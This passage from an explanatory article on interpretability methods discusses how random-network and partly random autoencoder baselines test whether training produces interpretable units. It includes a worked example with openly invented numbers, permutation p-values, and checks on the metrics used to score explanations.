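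However, this result doesn't quite fit the preservation account. A random model with one layer should disturb the tokens least, so its latents should be among the easiest to explain. The two teams' autoencoders or scoring methods may differ in a way that affects the results. Running both scoring methods on the same one-layer models would settle the question.

The second study, by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), used transformers trained on board games. Their autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues attribute this result to the data, since a language concept like "serendipitous" is rare and has its own word, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the same way.

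A simpler explanation may be that trained and random models score differently when a test requires information from several tokens. A typical chess feature is "there is a knight on F3". No single move in the record of a game settles whether that is true, because a later move may have taken the knight away, so a latent tied to one token can't express it. In ordinary text, however, a latent that responds to one word can get full marks on the fuzzing task. A language test that required information from several tokens might also separate trained models from random ones.

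Another possible test is to compare latents across models. Lan and colleagues took two trained models, paired latents that are active on the same tokens, and measured how similarly the directions of the paired latents are arranged in the two models. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, two of Google's open models, the similarity was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the latents at random.

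Random pairing is a good check on the pairing but does not test the effect of training. Two random models would each have a latent for "record", and these would pair up perfectly. The arrangement of the latents should not match, however, because with random embeddings "record" is no closer to "archive" than to "vegetables". To test whether the sparsity of text alone could produce the similarity, Lan and colleagues included a randomized Pythia-70M in their comparisons. That model is a demanding baseline because it kept its trained embeddings, which preserve some learned relations between words.

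### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report a result that sounds like Heap and colleagues' but addresses a different question. They use trained language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and randomize part of the autoencoder instead.

An autoencoder's encoder weights determine which activations make a latent active, and its decoder vectors are the directions it uses to rebuild the activations. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds. The Frozen Decoder has random decoder vectors that stay fixed. The Frozen Encoder has random encoder weights that stay fixed, so training changes only the thresholds and the decoder vectors. The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random decoder vectors, and training can change them, but each vector must keep a cosine similarity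 of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 latents, then used the description to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent. Half of them did. The Soft-Frozen Decoder's average accuracy was 0.87 according to the abstract and 0.88 according to the main text, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. The table gives the other results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma.

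| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a concept, such as a review's sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing changes latents so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

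Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders. The figures in their abstract are for the best baseline on each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In their tests, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for causal editing.

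The causal editing score also has a high floor. One Frozen Decoder for Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.5, but it still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. The score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving everything else alone, so an edit that does nothing presumably scores about 0.5.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder, the least random of the three, comes closest in interpretability. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with an entirely different direction. That is far above the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so the decoder can still learn a lot within this limit. The encoder can also learn when each latent should be active, which is all the interpretability score depends on. Korznikov and colleagues tried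 stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681, but they don't report interpretability for these versions.

The Frozen Encoder is the better test of whether a latent needs to learn what to respond to, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Some of those were still quite abstract, but the language model itself was trained, and a random direction through its activations can pick up distinctions it has learned, much as a random mixture of AlexNet's trained units sometimes still matched cars or wheels. These latents are evidence that autoencoder training isn't always necessary for an interpretable latent, but they don't show whether the language model's training was necessary.

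## How to choose and read a random baseline

Heap and colleagues' random models and Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders test different claims because they leave different things intact. Reading a random baseline requires knowing what it leaves intact, because a difference in scores can only come from what the randomization changed.

### What each baseline keeps and destroys

| Baseline | Keeps | Destroys | Claim it tests |
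|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialization | architecture and input data | everything training changed, including the size of the weights | Training raises the score |
| Random weights matched to trained ones | architecture, input data, and the mean and variance of each weight matrix | the arrangement of the weights and the shape of their distribution | More than the average size of the weights is responsible |
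| Shuffled trained weights | architecture, input data and the exact set of weight values | which connection has which weight | The arrangement of the weights is responsible |
| Noise inputs | trained weights | the consistent meaning of each input | The score is low when there is nothing to explain |
| Rotated layer | trained weights and all the information in the layer | the alignment of concepts with single units | Single units match concepts better than random mixtures do |
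| Random parts in the explaining tool | the trained network | some of what the tool learned | The tool has to learn those parts to score well |

Fresh initialization is the usual choice for vision networks. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, for example, uses a randomly initialized VGG-16 to check that a property comes from training, not just the architecture.

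Depending on the network, the random baseline's weights may also need to match the trained weights in magnitude. In a simple convolutional network, rescaling a layer's weights hardly affects how its units rank the images, so Network Dissection's labels would hardly change. Matching magnitude is more important in a transformer, where each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so larger weights can make the original token a smaller part of the sum.

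Shuffling preserves more than matching does because it also keeps any unusually large weights. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* uses this baseline, shuffling the values within each weight matrix of the trained models. In an image model, shuffling weights within a single filter preserves any learned preference for light or dark, because the filter's response to a uniform grey patch is the patch's brightness times the sum of the filter's weights, and the shuffle doesn't change that sum. Shuffling weights across the whole layer removes this preference too.

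Researchers can also randomize one layer at a time. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* reports an index of how sensitive AlexNet's units are to texture. The index averaged 0.18 in the second layer after training. When the researchers randomized this layer's weights but kept the trained first layer, the average over 100 random draws was 0.05. Training the second layer therefore added sensitivity beyond what the trained first layer provided. Randomizing the whole network couldn't have shown this, because it would also have changed the second layer's input.

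### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A layer of a trained network has 256 units, and 90 of them pass Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. The researchers also score 20 untrained copies, each with its own random weights. On average, 18 units pass in each copy.

No copy comes close to 90, so training clearly raised the count. Subtracting 18 from 90 gives the size of the excess, but it doesn't show that 18 of the units are products of chance and 72 are products of learning. Training may have kept the selectivity the layer started with, or it may have overwritten all of it and built 90 new detectors.

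Splitting the counts by concept type tells us more.

| Concept type | Trained network | Untrained copies, average | Untrained copies, range | Untrained average as a share of trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 11 | 5–18 | 92% |
| Texture | 20 | 5 | 1–11 | 25% |
| Material or part | 14 | 1 | 0–4 | 7% |
| Object | 44 | 1 | 0–3 | 2% |
| All | 90 | 18 | 9–31 | 20% |

The trained network has about as many colour units as the untrained copies, so a unit labelled "red" is almost no evidence of learning, but object units are 44 times as common after training. The overall figure of 20% is far too low for colours and far too high for objects.

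Even these types can be too broad. Grass counts as an object, but the barely trained AlexNet already matched it well, so a claim about one unit needs a comparison for that unit's concept.

The count also depends on the cut-off. If 60 units score 0.038 in the untrained copies and 0.042 in the trained network, a cut-off between those scores makes the counts differ by 60 although the scores are almost the same. The counts can also be equal when the scores differ widely, for example if the passing units average 0.15 in the trained network and 0.05 in the untrained copies. Plotting how many units exceed each possible cut-off, with a separate curve for every copy, reveals both problems.

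Score distributions can also hide differences in which concepts the units match. Twenty units that all match grass at 0.10 have the same distribution as twenty units that each match a different object at 0.10. Researchers therefore need to compare the counts, scores and concepts.

Researchers also need several random copies, because the number of passing units can vary widely between random networks, as the number of face units did in Baek and colleagues' study. In the invented example, a researcher with only one copy might have found 9 passing units or 31.

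It also helps to train several networks, because with only one, researchers can't tell whether another training run would give a similar count. If training made no difference, the chance that three trained networks would all rank above 20 untrained ones is 1 in 1,771.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that all interpretability research should make such comparisons. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

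Such a correction removes the salmon's apparent emotions, but it wouldn't remove Baek and colleagues' face units, which are far too numerous to be due to chance. The paper calls this the harder case, in which an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a random network.

An interpretability method picks the explanation that best fits a limited set of recordings from a network. The explanation is an estimate, since other recordings might have led to a different one. Researchers should therefore state what the explanation has to predict, which explanations they allowed, and how they measure error. In Network Dissection, a label has to predict which pixels activate the unit, the allowed labels are those in Broden, and IoU measures the fit.

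The paper distinguishes four ways in which such an estimate can fail. Applied to a single unit, they are:

- **Estimation error:** another sample of images would give the unit a different label.
- **Misspecification:** none of the allowed labels fits the unit well.
- **Non-identifiability:** two labels, such as "road" and "car", fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researchers measured overlap with lamps but report that the network learned to detect lamps.

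Random baselines help mainly with the last of these. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem, and no random baseline solves it. If "road" and "car" fit equally well, researchers should report both.

To compare a trained network with B random ones, the paper uses a standard formula for the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the trained network were just another random one:

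$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

In the invented example, none of the 20 copies reached 90 passing units, so p is 1/21, or 0.048. If 9 of the copies had at least 12 colour units, p for colour would be 10/21, or 0.48.

According to the paper, 20 random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, but this holds only for a single test. Testing the four concept types separately, with the threshold divided by four, requires at least 79 networks. Testing each of the 256 units separately requires at least 5,119. A way to test single units with fewer networks is to choose a concept and record the highest score that any unit reaches for it in each random network. If a trained unit beats the maximum scores from all 20 networks, its p-value is 0.048, even after allowing for the other 255 units.

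The paper applies its test to probes, which are simple models trained to predict something from a network's activations. In the first experiment, probes predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies. This is probably because words such as "terrible" reveal the sentiment, and a random layer doesn't erase them. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers of the trained model beat those on the random copies.

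The third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The 100 random copies of the model kept its trained token embeddings, and probes on those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Probes on the output of the last random layer explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations.

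A difference can be highly significant and still be small, because random copies of a large network may give almost identical results. The random layers also lost some information about location, so a trained model that passed its embeddings along unchanged would have beaten them by about seven percentage points. To show that a model adds information, researchers have to compare it with its input as well as with random layers. For a vision unit, that could mean checking whether the average colour of an image predicts the unit's activation equally well.

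The paper exempts some research from these demands. Researchers who are browsing units for hypotheses don't need a baseline yet, and studies of what people understand have a different aim.

### Checking the score itself

A comparison with random networks is informative only if the score falls when an explanation gets worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 ways of scoring explanations meet this condition. They illustrate the problem with a unit that responds to pets and is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the dogs and the cat.

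| Explanation | Share of active pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first score can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because it ignores pictures that leave the unit inactive. Raters produce a score of this kind when they look only at a unit's most activating images and decide whether a label fits. The second score can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only IoU gives the right answer its highest score and every wrong answer a lower one. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the first score recall and the second precision. The measure that Gale and colleagues call precision corresponds to the first.)

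Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. The Missing Labels Test removes a random half of the labels for the correct concept, which makes the explanation too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds the concept's label to random inputs until it has twice as many labels, which makes the explanation too broad. In both tests, the score should fall by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score passes if this happens for more than 90% of units, both real ones from vision and language models and simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

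Five scores passed: IoU, the F1-score (a related measure of overlap), correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Scores that failed did so mainly because most concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active on 0.1% of inputs, and an explanation covers all of these plus an equal number of others. The extra inputs lower IoU from 1 to 0.5, but they lower the area under the ROC curve (AUC) only from 1 to 0.9995, because nearly all the inactive inputs are still labelled correctly.

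This affects several scores used to compare trained and random networks. Oikarinen and colleagues class the human-prediction task as roughly an AUC, and Heap and colleagues' fuzzing score is also an AUC. Korznikov and colleagues' test, in which half the passages activate the latent, has a similar weakness. For a latent active on 0.1% of passages, a description twice as broad as it should be would wrongly match only about one inactive passage in 1,000, so the test would rarely detect the excess breadth. This insensitivity could partly explain why fully trained and partly random autoencoders score so closely, though Oikarinen and colleagues didn't examine that comparison.

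Correlation passes when researchers sample inputs evenly but fails when half the sample consists of highly activating inputs. Bills and colleagues used the second kind of sampling to score GPT-2's neurons, so a vague explanation could score well in their work.

A metric that passes both tests still needs a random baseline. IoU passes both, yet the barely trained AlexNet had high IoU scores for grass. The tests change the labels but not the network, so they can't show whether a good match required training.

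It also helps to test a method on units whose function is already known. Oikarinen and colleagues did this with units such as those in a classifier's last layer, each of which stands for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Correlation did best, at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for IoU.

Korznikov and colleagues did something similar for sparse autoencoders by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. So an autoencoder could reconstruct the activations well without finding most of the features.

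### Objections to random baselines

A random network already has useful structure, and some researchers object to using it as a baseline for that reason. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* describes how the filters and layered structure of convolutional networks make them useful for detecting, classifying and denoising images even without training. But this is also why the comparison is needed. The random network shows what the architecture and the images provide by themselves, so that only the rest is attributed to training.

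The objection matters when a random network yields a surprising result. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) took the number units in a shuffled AlexNet as evidence that such units can arise without learning. Zhang and Wu called that conclusion absurd and blamed the test. A random baseline can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect it to give the same result.

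More data can help show whether units in a random network are really selective or only appear so by chance. Number units became rarer in Zhang and Wu's larger samples, whereas Baek and colleagues' face units kept their preference on new sets of faces.

Two networks can have equal scores but very different features. Heap and colleagues found this in the random Pythia models, whose latents mostly responded to single tokens. If a trained network only ties with the baseline, its score isn't evidence of learning, but the network may still have learned something. A second measure, such as token entropy, may reveal the difference. Researchers should choose this measure before they see the results, because trained and random networks differ in so many ways that anyone who looks for a difference will nearly always find one.

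Random baselines may also lead researchers to dismiss selectivity that a unit had before training but that later layers came to rely on. The baseline correctly shows that training wasn't needed for the match, but the unit still matters to the network. Researchers can't detect this inheritance with fresh random copies, because the units in those copies don't correspond to the trained ones. They need the trained network's own starting weights. They can then correlate each unit's activations on the same images before and after training, and check whether these correlations are higher than those between randomly paired units. Mistry and colleagues made a similar comparison for number neurons.

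Finally, a unit can far exceed the baseline without the network using it. Removing the unit can fail to reveal whether the network uses it, because other units may carry the same information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Setting just one of the units to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1. A test of whether a network uses a unit should therefore switch the unit on as well as off.
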